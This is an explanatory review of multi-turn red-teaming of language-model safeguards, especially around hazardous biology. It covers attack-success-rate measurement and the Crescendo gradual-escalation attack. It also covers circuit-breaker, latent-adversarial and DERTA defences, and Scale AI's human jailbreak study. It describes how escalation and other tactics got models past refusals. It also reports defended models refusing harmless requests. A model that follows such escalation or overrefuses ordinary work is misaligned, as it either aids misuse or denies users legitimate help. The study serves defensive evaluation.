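# Multi-turn human red-teaming of AI safeguards against hazardous biology

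## How models are made to refuse, and how attacks on refusals are scored

Human red-teaming of an AI model means paying or inviting people to break its safeguards, so that the developer can measure the weaknesses and fix them. In multi-turn red-teaming, the tester holds a conversation with the model and can adapt each message to its last reply. Some of these safeguards are meant to stop chat systems such as ChatGPT from helping anyone cause harm with biology. People who design safeguards usually test them with automated attacks, which are cheaper. A program or another model writes each attack without human guidance, and the whole attack fits in one message. These tests have made some defences look stronger than they are. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* that skilled people, given a chat window and half an hour, could break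 defences that had stopped nearly all automated single-message attacks.

Interpreting such a result requires some knowledge of how models come to refuse requests and what an attack success rate measures.

### What a model does with a conversation

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation one token (roughly a word or part of one) at a time. The model keeps no memory between messages. When a user sends a fifth message, the chat software passes the model the whole exchange so far, including the model's own four replies, and the model computes its next reply from all of it. A multi-turn attack can therefore use earlier replies to influence later ones. The software usually draws each token at random from the likelier candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how far it strays from the likeliest. As a result, the model may refuse a request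 on one try and answer it on the next.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build such a model in stages. Pre-training runs for weeks or months over billions or trillions of examples and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the base model through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Refusal training is part of post-training and teaches the model to decline requests its developer has ruled out. It adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network (the "weights") so that a polite refusal becomes by far the most likely continuation of a forbidden request.

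Refusal training does not obviously remove what the model learned before. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, at an ordinary temperature setting and with no trick in the wording. The model answered none of them when given one try each, but with 100 tries each, it gave at least one answer to half of them that a second model, acting as judge, counted as forbidden content. A rough check by hand put the share at 42%. Some of the outputs were incoherent, so the judge may have counted some noise as forbidden content, but Nguyen and colleagues think the training probably makes forbidden answers unlikely rather than impossible.

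Standard refusal training also teaches the model to make a yes-or-no decision about each request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) showed the weakness of this approach in o3, a model from the researchers' own company, OpenAI. o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request but refused a slightly more malicious-sounding request for exactly the same technical information.

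Developers protect biology first because, as Bengio and colleagues report, tests before release in 2025 could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. It is hard to decide which biology questions a model should refuse because most high-risk ones are dual-use, so a researcher and a would-be attacker can ask the same thing in the same words.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score between 0 and 1. With invented numbers, a full answer that breaks the rules might earn 0.9 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general answer that leaves out the dangerous detail 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5 and o3 on 620 biology-related prompts. Of GPT-5's unsafe answers, 14.7% were of moderate or high harm, against 42.7% of o3's, but the two models differ in much besides safety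 training. In a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in safety training, the new method matched refusal training on safety for these prompts and scored about half a point higher on a four-point helpfulness scale.

### Three kinds of protection

A refusal-trained model still has hazardous knowledge but declines to give it. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows chosen knowledge but keeps its other abilities. If that works, an attacker who talks the model out of refusing still gets nothing useful. A classifier safeguard leaves the main model unchanged and adds a separate model that reads the conversation and blocks it when it finds forbidden content. An attacker then has to get past both models, and the second is not trained to be helpful.

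Bengio and colleagues regard training against attacks, unlearning and filters as useful, but none as sufficient. Training against attacks works but leaves gaps. Current unlearning methods can fail under attack and can damage a model's other abilities. Filters are very effective against misuse, but they need extra computing and some attacks get through. The common advice is therefore to use the three together.

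The difference between a model and a product matters when interpreting test results. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, filters and other software. Li and colleagues added no filters to the defences they attacked, so their results concern the models alone. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Whoever runs a copy can leave out the filter, because the download includes only the protections trained into the weights.

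### The list and the attacker

A test of refusals needs a list of forbidden requests, an attacker, a judge who decides whether each answer counts, and a way of turning the judgements into a rate. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, put these parts into a standard form. Their list holds 510 forbidden behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that come with an image, in seven categories, one of which covers chemical and biological weapons and drugs. An attack method turns each behaviour into test messages. The model under test answers each one, up to a fixed length, and a judge marks every answer 1 or 0. The attack success rate is the average of the marks:

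ASR = (c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N) / N

where c is the mark and N the number of test messages. Twelve successes in 48 messages make 25%. The fixed length may look fussy, but with the scoring methods of earlier studies the permitted length of the answer could by itself change the rate by up to 30%.

HarmBench counts an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do the forbidden thing, even if it did it badly. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure the safeguard separately from the model's ability, since otherwise a weak model would look safe. So a high success rate does not show that the answers would help an attacker. HarmBench also excludes requests that many people would make for good reasons, because the researchers thought developers would be unlikely to block them. This avoids ambiguous cases, but it leaves out the dual-use questions where much of the difficulty in biology lies.

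Every test also assumes a level of access for the attacker. An attacker with only a chat window can type messages and read replies, like any ordinary user. An attacker who uses the model through its programming interface may also be able to, for example, see the probabilities behind the model's words or edit its earlier replies. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes to a message would make a forbidden answer more likely, or can retrain the model.

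More access to a model does not guarantee a stronger attack. Li and colleagues gave their human testers a chat window and a choice of three temperature settings. Two of the six automated attacks in the same study used the model's internals, but the human testers still did better, though they had more turns. Testing through a chat window is also realistic, since most people who might misuse a commercial model would have that access.

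### Judges and their mistakes

The simplest judge searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Nguyen and colleagues compared this with a stricter judge, a model that graded whether each answer was specific and convincing. One of their eight attacks translates the request into a language scarce in training data. Across three small models, it succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96%) by the phrase search but in only 4 of 150 (2.7%) by the stricter judge, so it ranked first among the attacks by the phrase search and last by the stricter judge. In a sample of 50 answers from one of the models, 31 only translated the request back into English.

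Language-model judges do better, though they disagree with one another. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six of them with human labels on two sets of answers. HarmBench's judge agreed with people consistently well and JADES agreed best, but results still varied with the choice of judge. Li and colleagues used both human reviewers and GPT-4o. When GPT-4o judged the automated attacks alone, it often accepted partial answers or harmful text unrelated to the request, so they counted a success only if a human reviewer agreed. For the human attacks, reviewers judged first and GPT-4o then rejected between 6% and 12% of the successes they had approved, which, if anything, lowers the reported success rates for human attacks.

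Errors like these do not cancel out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected rate as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two models that both truly fail half the time. On the first, the judge catches 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures, so the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 60%. On the second it catches 76% and miscounts 16%, which gives 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, and one model still looks much safer than the other.

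The formula implies that judge errors can account for most of the recorded successes against a strong defence. If an attack truly succeeds 1% of the time and the judge counts 5% of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 6%.

### One set of results, several rates

Suppose a bookshop trains its chat assistant never to give away the endings of ten detective novels. A tester holds four conversations about each novel, with five messages in each, for a total of 40 conversations and 200 messages. The assistant gives away an ending once in each of eight conversations. Three of these are about one novel, two are about another, and three more novels account for one each. It never gives one away in reply to an opening message.

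| Unit | Successes | Total | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden request (novel) | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| Conversation | 8 | 40 | 20% |
| Attempt (one message and its reply) | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| Opening message only | 0 | 40 | 0% |

All four figures are correct. A single-turn test would have produced the last one. Studies also differ on whether an attempt is one message or a whole conversation.

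Chouldechova and colleagues point out that most published attack success rates measure the share of goals, meaning forbidden requests, that the attacker got answered at least once, rather than the share of attacks that succeeded. These rates rise with the number of tries. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1%, 90 tries give about 60%, and 392 tries give 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison in which researchers reported 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. They scored the best of 392 answers per request for their method, but only a single answer per request for the rival.

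Changing the answer budget can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues first measured two attacks on the same model at 32% and 64%. When they limited each attack to at most five answers per request, the rates became 66% and 16%. The second attack also lost some of its starting points in the change, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The formula fits repeated, independent tries, but not a conversation in which a person learns from each refusal and changes the next message.

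### Why rates from different studies do not line up

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists six things that a safety test has to specify before anyone can interpret its rate. They are what counts as forbidden, what access the attacker has, how many attempts the attacker gets and when to stop, how the judge treats partial answers and refusals, how many harmless requests the defence wrongly refuses, and the exact model version, settings and tools used. If any of these is missing, two rates that look alike may measure different things.

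Ulurmak and Kurban decline to compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks because the studies differ in their lists of requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. They would also want to know whether each trial starts from a fresh conversation, and whether one harmful reply counts as success or the attacker must complete a whole task. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, add that papers tend to report an attack's best case. Some attacks work only in one carefully tuned version while others work in many, and comparing only their best cases hides this difference.

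A comparison is more reliable within one study that uses the same requests and the same judge, but the two sides may still not have equal chances. Li and colleagues gave each person 30 minutes and as many turns as would fit, whereas the automated attacks had one turn and a fixed amount of computing. The people also cost far more. A different limit on time or money could have changed either figure, and Li and colleagues warn against treating their results as a one-to-one contest or as proof that human red-teaming is superior. They claim only that the defences they tested were vulnerable to people in conversation, and that the automated tests had not shown how vulnerable.

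## Gradual escalation: the 2024 Crescendo study and later tests of why it works

Four months before Li, Han and colleagues published their human tests, the Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) described an attack called Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. Crescendo is a well-known form of gradual escalation, a multi-turn attack that starts with acceptable questions and moves in small steps towards one the model refuses. It requires only a chat window.

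The bookshop assistant that must not give away endings illustrates this structure. It refuses when a customer asks outright who the murderer is. Another customer starts with the author and the setting, moves on to the characters, and then keeps asking the assistant to expand on something it has just written. These later messages need not mention the ending, because they only refer to the assistant's own replies. After a few rounds, the assistant may have written most of the solution. Russinovich and colleagues compare this with the foot-in-the-door effect in psychology, where agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

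### Why a check on each message misses it

Suppose the bookshop adds a filter that scores each customer message from 0 to 1 for how strongly it asks for an ending, and blocks anything above 0.5. The patient customer's five messages score 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so they all pass. Adding up the scores would catch this customer, whose total is 1.05, but a customer who sends 20 harmless messages at 0.05 each would have almost the same total, 1.0. The direction of the conversation distinguishes the two customers, and a filter can detect it only by evaluating the messages and replies together.

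Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in security research), classified 45 multi-turn attack methods partly by how much a monitor would have to read to notice them. For gradual escalation, it usually has to read the whole conversation. Other attacks spread a request over several conversations, which a monitor would have to link. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can still act before the end, since it can update its estimate of the risk with each new message.

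Refusal training has a similar weakness. Russinovich and colleagues noted that every public jailbreak test they knew of used single messages. Multi-turn examples are harder to collect because each message depends on the particular model's last reply.

### What the Microsoft researchers tested

Russinovich and colleagues wrote 15 forbidden tasks, ranging from misinformation and profanity to drugs and weapons. They tried ten by hand on seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with at most four attempts per task, and succeeded in 69 of the 70 pairs of task and model. In two of the 69, the model wrote the forbidden answer and a separate Google filter then caught it, an early sign that an output filter can stop answers that a model's own training does not prevent.

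They also automated the attack with a program that used GPT-4 to write the messages. Each run allowed up to ten turns. When the target refused, the program removed the refused question from the conversation and tried a different one, up to ten times. GPT-4 also judged the answers, and the researchers read the highest-scoring ones. Over ten runs on each of 50 tasks from a public list, the attack succeeded in 56.2% of runs on GPT-4 and 82.6% on Gemini Pro. The best of four other automated attacks succeeded in 40% and 42.4%, respectively.

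Crescendo's lead looks smaller when counted by task. On GPT-4, it succeeded at least once on 98% of the tasks, compared with 86% for the best rival. The headline claim that Crescendo did 29–61% better on GPT-4 seems to come from dividing the gap by Crescendo's own success rate. The lead was 16 to 34 percentage points.

The program succeeded at least once on 91 of 100 further tasks drawn from HarmBench. Russinovich and colleagues then succeeded by hand on the other nine, so people did better than the automated version using the same basic method.

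*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested Crescendo and four other multi-turn attacks under equal limits on turns, retries and starting strategies. Some lost much of their advantage under these limits, and the choice of judge again changed the success rates substantially.

### The defences they tried and proposed

Russinovich and colleagues tested two existing defences on GPT-4, which wrap each user message in a reminder to behave responsibly. The reminders lowered Crescendo's success on some of the harder tasks but made little difference to others, such as political misinformation. This is roughly what one would expect, since both defences work on one message at a time.

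Russinovich and colleagues proposed three other defences. Developers could remove harmful material from the training data, though some would slip through and retraining a large model is expensive. They could use the attack program to generate Crescendo-style conversations and add these to refusal training. Or they could filter both users' messages and the model's replies, though some categories, especially misinformation, are hard for a filter to recognise. Russinovich and colleagues also advised anyone building on a language model to assume that someone will eventually jailbreak it. They had told the affected companies about the attack three months before publishing, and one organisation worked with them to improve its filters.

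Models newer than those in that study resist conversational attacks better, though unevenly. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) ran two other automated multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, with five turns each. The stronger attack succeeded on 80.5% of requests against Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model, but on 13.8% against GPT-5.6 Luna and 46.5% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, both recent models.

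### Escalation or mere persistence?

It is easier to show that the attack works than to establish why. A conversation gives the attacker more tries than a single message and fills the model's input with text, and either could explain the success even if the gradual escalation had no effect.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tried to separate the explanations. They put the same 100 forbidden requests to four models in three ways. In the direct condition, the attacker simply asked. In the persistence condition, the attacker rephrased the same request after each refusal, up to ten times. In the escalation condition, the attacker started with safe, related topics and worked up to the request within ten turns. GPT-4o scored every reply from 1 to 5, and a request counted as a success if any reply scored at least 4.

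| Share of requests answered | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 34% | 43% | 12% | 5% |
| Persistence | 37% | 45% | 18% | 9% |
| Gradual escalation | 96% | 82% | 71% | 44% |

Rephrasing added between two and six points, while escalation added between 39 and 62. At least on these models, asking again in the same conversation achieved very little, but repeated attempts in new conversations may still explain some multi-turn results.

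The comparison is less clean than it looks in the table because the conditions differ in more than the order of the questions. For the escalation condition, the researchers used the published program from *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which also removes refused questions from the conversation and has a second model write intermediate steps. It sent an average of 16 messages per request in the paper's own tests. Even with the same number of turns, the two conditions can leave the model with very different amounts of relevant text. After refusing a persistent attacker ten times, the model has almost nothing on the subject to build on, compared with several pages after ten answers.

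A second experiment in the same survey addresses part of this problem. Every conversation had the same number of turns and ended with one of 50 forbidden questions, and only the earlier questions differed. These became steadily more objectionable, stayed mild throughout, or came in random order. The seven targets were open-weight models, mostly small and now old.

| Share of final questions answered | Steadily rising | Mild throughout | Random order |
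|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama 3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

The rising order was never worse than the others, but it clearly beat both only on Llama 3. Mild questions throughout did exactly as well on the two Vicuna models, as did the random order on Mistral. The rising order's lead on Gemma, 72% to 66%, is a difference of three questions out of 50. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues conclude only that the results are consistent with order contributing something beyond the amount of text, which seems about right. Almost any run-up may work on weakly protected models, so the case for escalation in particular rests mainly on the better-protected ones.

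Russinovich and colleagues had looked at the same question on a much smaller scale. They took a three-message conversation that ended with Llama 2 70B writing a paragraph containing a swear word, and measured how likely the reply was to open with "Sure" instead of "I", which usually begins a refusal from this model. The probability was 99.9% with all three messages and 17.3% without the first. It dropped below 1% when the last message named the word outright instead of referring to the model's earlier text. The result comes from one conversation on one subject, and the opening word is only a proxy for a full answer.

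It also fits poorly with a later finding. Wei and colleagues replayed successful attacks from two other programs in fresh conversations, leaving out the earliest messages, and found that about half of the messages were enough on average to get equally far. Early turns may therefore matter less for making the model more compliant than for helping the attacker work out what to ask later.

### What changes inside the model

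A language model turns each token of text into a long list of numbers, called the token's internal representation. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to use these lists to distinguish, for example, harmful text from harmless text. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) used probes to study how a Crescendo conversation affects a model.

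A later study tested Crescendo on Llama 3 8B and a copy hardened with "circuit breakers", a defence that retrains a model to disrupt its internal representations of harmful content so that the answer breaks down. The developers of circuit breakers had reported that single-turn attacks of kinds not used in training succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against the hardened copy and 64.2% against the original. The two studies used different lists and judges, but the gap between 3.8% and 54.2% is hard to attribute to scoring.

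To find out why Crescendo works, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless single-turn request-and-answer pairs. The probes classified new examples of the same kind with over 99% accuracy. The researchers carried out five successful Crescendo conversations by hand because they did not fully trust the automated judge. For each conversation, they kept the final, forbidden answer fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model saw.

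When the context included only the last exchange, the probe usually classed a large share of the answer's tokens as harmful. Adding the previous exchange cut that share sharply in four of the five cases, and adding more tended to cut it further. When the researchers replaced the whole conversation with the direct forbidden request, the share rose again for the same answer. Their explanation is that no single message in the conversation carries an obviously harmful context, so the model stays in a region of its internal space associated with harmless requests, and neither the refusal nor the circuit breaker triggers.

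Pasting the entire conversation into one user message gave almost identical probe results, so the division into turns seems to matter little compared with the text. Hiding the model's earlier replies when it generated the final answer raised the share of harmful answers in some conversations but barely changed it in others. Russinovich and colleagues had stressed the influence of the model's own words, but this evidence suggests that the user's messages sometimes account for most of the effect.

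This account has gaps, some of which Bullwinkel and colleagues point out. They examined one attack on two versions of one small model, using five conversations. A probe trained only on single exchanges may be detecting some other difference between those and a long conversation, not the model's representation of harm. A shift in the representations during a successful attack also does not prove that the shift caused the success.

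*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) examined three models of similar size under three automated attacks, including Crescendo. It recorded each model's internal state at the end of the attacker's message, before any answer, and based some of its measures on multi-turn conversations instead of single requests. By these measures, harmful conversations became easier to tell from harmless ones as they went on, and were easiest to tell apart when the model had the full history. The signal for harm was only weakly related to the signal that separated successful attacks from failed ones.

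The two studies can both be right. A detector built on single requests may miss the harm in a long conversation even though a detector built on conversations can still find it. If so, the model encodes where the conversation has gone, but its refusal does not depend closely enough on that information. Husieva and Alvarez's results are also correlational, and they suggest that part of the effect may arise because later messages in an attack are more explicit.

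### How much of this is about biology

Very little of this research tested biology specifically. One of Russinovich and colleagues' 15 tasks asked for a method of making a biological toxin. It was not among the ten they tried by hand, but their automated program succeeded at it at least once on each of the five models it attacked, as judged by GPT-4. The reminder defences reduced the program's success on this task. The escalation experiments in the 2026 survey used general lists of harmful requests, and the rates cover those lists as a whole.

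One of the ten objectives Bullwinkel and colleagues tested was biological, a guide to engineering a dangerous pathogen. The automated attack succeeded in 66.7% of runs on the original model and 62.5% on the hardened one. Neither percentage is possible with the 20 runs they planned per objective, so some runs were apparently not counted. This objective was not among the five conversations they analysed in depth, so their findings about internal representations do not come from biology. They say they wrote their criteria for success without domain expertise. A success means that a model judged the answer to look like a step-by-step guide, and nobody with the relevant training checked whether the steps were correct.

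## Human red teamers against four refusal defences, 2024

In the summer of 2024, Li and colleagues at the data company Scale AI had professional testers attack four new defences, using 240 forbidden requests from HarmBench. One of the defences was circuit breakers, which Bullwinkel and colleagues later attacked with Crescendo in a smaller test. Automated attacks had mostly failed against three of the four defences. The human testers got forbidden answers to between half and nearly 90% of the requests, depending on the defence.

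### How the four defences work

All four defences start from Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024 after training it to refuse harmful requests. Each defence adds training meant to make those refusals harder to get around.

Representation rerouting (RR) is the training method behind circuit breakers. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model how to reply to a forbidden request, whereas RR changes the model's internal representations as it writes a forbidden answer. The developers run harmful conversations through the original model and a copy, and adjust the copy until its representations point in a direction unrelated to the original's. They usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On harmless conversations, the training penalises any departure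 from the original, so that the copy stays useful. If an attacker later gets the copy to start a forbidden answer, its representations drift away from those it needs to continue sensibly, and the text turns into nonsense.

The answer sets off the defence, so in principle the wording of the request should not matter. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Surface Alignment* that the nonsense replies limit the method's usefulness wherever people need a clear refusal. One of Scale AI's testers reported that a single garbled reply spoiled the rest of the conversation, so the tester had to go back or start again.

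CYGNET is a commercial model from Gray Swan AI that uses the same circuit-breaking idea. Its weights are not public. In Gray Swan's chat window, the circuit breaker ended the conversation when it detected harmful content, but API users could carry on.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) builds an attacker into the training itself. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, describe a version in which the attacker writes no text at all. It changes the model's internal numbers directly, and each training step has two parts:

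1. Choose a small disturbance δ that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible.
2. With δ still in place, adjust the model's weights θ so that the refusal becomes as likely as possible.

Suppose the bookshop assistant has a 1% chance of giving away the ending when a customer asks for it. The attacker's step might disturb the assistant's internal numbers until that chance is 60%. The second step changes the weights until the assistant refuses despite the disturbance. Sheshadri and colleagues limited the size of the disturbance, applied it at several layers, and disturbed only the request's tokens, not the answer's. The hope is that a model that refuses under this kind of pressure will also refuse when an unfamiliar message pushes its internal state the same way.

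Before the training, five kinds of automated attack succeeded against Llama 3 8B at rates of 9% to 49%. After it, none succeeded more than 7% of the time. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried to break the model by hand, which they found relatively difficult, though some approaches still worked. There was therefore published evidence, a month before Scale AI's results, that people might do better than automated attacks.

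DERTA, short for decoupled refusal training, comes from *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), by researchers at Tencent and universities in Hong Kong and Shenzhen. They noticed that refusals in training data nearly always come in the first few words, and that trained models follow the same pattern. Across 800 attack messages, Llama 3 8B Instruct produced refusal words in the first five tokens of 478 answers and later in only two.

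DERTA trains a model to stop at any point in a harmful answer, using two methods. In the first, the model sees the opening of a harmful answer, cut off at a random length and followed by a refusal. It is trained only on the refusal, so it learns to switch to refusing without learning to produce the harmful text. The second method uses a whole harmful answer and, at every token, raises the probability that the next word is "sorry". A 200-token answer therefore provides 200 training examples of stopping, compared with one from the first method.

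The developers tested DERTA mainly on larger models. On the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, it cut the average success rate of six attacks from 70.6% to 8.8%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Two of the six attacks still succeeded more than 20% of the time.

### The Scale AI test

Li and colleagues used the text requests from HarmBench's official test set, except those about copyright, leaving 240. They chose only defences that nobody had tuned against one particular attack, so that none would look good just because it had been trained on that attack. Testers used the four models through a plain chat window with no filters and could see only the models' replies. They could not write the start of a model's reply, a known way around refusals that some programming interfaces allow.

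Each request went through a fixed procedure:

1. One tester had up to 30 minutes to get a forbidden answer and then rated the attempt as failed, partly successful or fully successful.
2. After a partial success, a second tester started from scratch, without seeing what the first had tried.
3. A reviewer checked each full success against HarmBench's definition. If the reviewer rejected it, a third tester started again, and a second reviewer checked that result.
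4. GPT-4o judged whatever the reviewers had approved, and Li and colleagues threw out anything it rejected.

Up to three people could therefore work on one request, for up to 90 minutes in total. However, according to the written description of the procedure, a second person stepped in only after a partial success, so if the first tester failed completely, only one person may have tried the request.

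Unlike typical users, most of the testers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. All were native English speakers with a university degree, and a minority had university-level experience in chemistry, biology or cybersecurity. At least six testers worked on each defence.

For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six attack programs with HarmBench's settings. Each program attacked with a single message. Crescendo, which attacks through conversation, was the obvious program to add, but Microsoft had not yet released its code.

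### What people and programs achieved

The figures below give the share of the 240 requests for which an attacker got at least one accepted forbidden answer. The "combined" column counts a request if any of the programs succeeded on it.

| Defence | People | Programs combined | Best single program | Average time to a human success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 13.9 minutes |
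| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% | 35.0% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% (developers' figure) | 0% (developers' figure) | 16.5 minutes |

Li and colleagues did not run any attack programs against CYGNET. The zeros come from the paper in which its developers introduced it, which used the same set of HarmBench requests but not exactly the same programs, and perhaps different background instructions to the model. Li and colleagues warn readers not to compare the two CYGNET figures directly. They left out one result of 7.9% from the developers' paper because the attack fed numbers straight into the model in place of text, which no chat user could do.

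The testers reached CYGNET through the programming interface, where a conversation could continue after the circuit breaker triggered, which the chat window did not allow. The 70.4% human success rate counts only the 169 requests on which they succeeded before that point. They succeeded on another 17 afterwards, which would bring the total to 77.5%.

DERTA fits the headline finding least well. Automated attacks did badly against RR and LAT, but each of the six got between 16% and 35% of the requests past DERTA, and together they got more than two-thirds past it. Standard tests would have shown that this version of DERTA was weak. The gap between human and automated attacks was about 20 percentage points for DERTA, compared with 43 for RR and 65 for LAT.

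### A low automated score did not mean a strong defence

A developer choosing by the automated scores would have picked CYGNET, at 0%, over RR, at 8.3%. But human red teamers got past CYGNET on 45 more requests than they did with RR. As already mentioned, this comparison is weaker because one of the two automated scores comes from a different laboratory.

RR and LAT allow a cleaner comparison because Li and colleagues ran the same automated attacks on both. Combined, those attacks succeeded on 20 requests against RR and 24 against LAT. Human red teamers succeeded on 124 against RR and 181 against LAT, so the gap grew from four requests to 57, almost a quarter of all the requests.

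Some of the difference between defences may come from the testers. The group changed during the project, and its members' skill varied. Their comments on DERTA, CYGNET and LAT refer to RR as a model they had already worked on, which suggests that they tested RR first, when they had the least practice with this kind of defence. If so, its 51.7% may somewhat overstate its strength. Lack of practice is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though, because several testers also described RR's collapse into nonsense as a new kind of obstacle that made them work more slowly and carefully.

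Time to success was also a poor guide to a defence's strength. Red teamers succeeded least often against RR, but their successes came faster on average than those against LAT or CYGNET. These averages exclude failed attempts and cannot exceed 30 minutes, so they mostly reflect the easier requests.

Of the successful attacks, 91.6% took more than one message. This is consistent with the idea that the defences, which their developers had tested mostly on single messages, were weak in conversation. It doesn't prove it, because nobody asked the testers to attack with only one message, and people who are free to hold a conversation usually do. The other 8.4% of successes came from a single message, where the defences were supposed to be strongest. Later work on automated conversational attackers examined whether the people, the number of turns or the number of attempts explains the gap.

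### The chemical and biological requests

Of the 240 requests, 42 fell into HarmBench's category for chemical and biological weapons and drugs. Li and colleagues report results by category only in a bar chart without figures, so the exact success rate for these 42 is unavailable. Against DERTA, the red teamers failed on 29 of the 240 requests, so they got answers to at least 13 of the 42 even if all 29 failures were in this category. They failed too often against the other three defences for the totals to give a similar minimum.

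Even a precise figure would be weak evidence about biology. The category mixes biological weapons with chemicals and illegal drugs, and few of the testers had the training to tell a correct technical answer from one that was only plausible. The reviewers and GPT-4o also applied HarmBench's rule, which counts a forbidden answer even if it is badly done, and a 2024 model with 8 billion weights could easily write a confident but useless answer. The same team tested hazardous biology separately, with different questions and much more time, on a model trained to forget such knowledge.

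### Is the human figure a lower bound?

Li and colleagues call their human success rates a conservative lower bound because GPT-4o was the last filter and could only remove successes that the reviewers had approved. For the automated attacks, they used GPT-4o as the first filter, after checking 100 answers from those attacks that it had marked as harmless and finding none that were harmful.

GPT-4o accepted 88.4% of the approved successes against RR. Without this last filter, the rate would have been about 58% instead of 51.7% for RR, and about 85% instead of 75.4% for LAT. The published rates are lower bounds in the sense that a more lenient reading of the same conversations would raise them.

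These figures are probably lower bounds for a second reason. A real attacker could spend days instead of half an hour, recruit more people, and would usually want answers to a few requests, not 240 unrelated ones. Li and colleagues did not limit the number of messages within the half hour, and they suggest that future defences might do so.

Neither argument makes the rates a lower bound for people in general, because the testers were experienced professionals and some requests were attempted by two or three of them.

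The rates for the programs, by contrast, understate what automated attacks can achieve. Li and colleagues describe the combined rate as an upper bound on automated attacks, but it is an upper bound only for those six programs at their default settings. Later work on circuit breakers showed that automated attacks could succeed much more often.

### Some of the cost fell on ordinary users

Li and colleagues also surveyed the testers about each model. The survey was optional and the replies are anecdotal, but they agree that the defences could make models refuse harmless requests, which the success rates do not measure. Testers found that CYGNET refused to discuss some harmless subjects. LAT sometimes refused harmless questions, especially after refusing a harmful one, and was hard to bring back to normal conversation. One tester thought all the models were too safe and would not have wanted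 to use any of them.

The developers, Sheshadri and colleagues, had found this effect to be small, reporting that their model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. But they counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and their harmless requests were single messages that GPT-4 had written. A model that stops cooperating in the middle of a long conversation could easily pass such a test.

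### The conversations as a public dataset

Li and colleagues released the successful conversations as a dataset called Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). It holds 2,912 messages in 537 conversations, or between five and six messages each on average. Every conversation carries a label for its main tactic, the time the tester took, and the tester's own note on the approach. There are seven labels, which Scale AI had built up over dozens of commercial testing projects:

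- direct request
- echoing
- hidden intention streamline
- injection
- obfuscation
- output format
- request framing

"Hidden intention streamline" means a series of messages that look harmless one by one but add up to a forbidden request, a tactic closely related to gradual escalation. A direct request asks for the forbidden content outright. Both were effective against all four defences. The success of direct requests is surprising because they are the first thing models are trained to refuse.

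Before release, Li and colleagues removed all the models' answers and many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and had lawyers check the rest against American export controls. Researchers must apply for access, and the team told the developers of the defences about its findings before publishing. The table above lists 685 successes against the four defences, so at least 148 successful conversations are missing from the released set. Because of these removals, the dataset is of little use for testing biological safeguards and cannot show how a model's answers moved a conversation forward.

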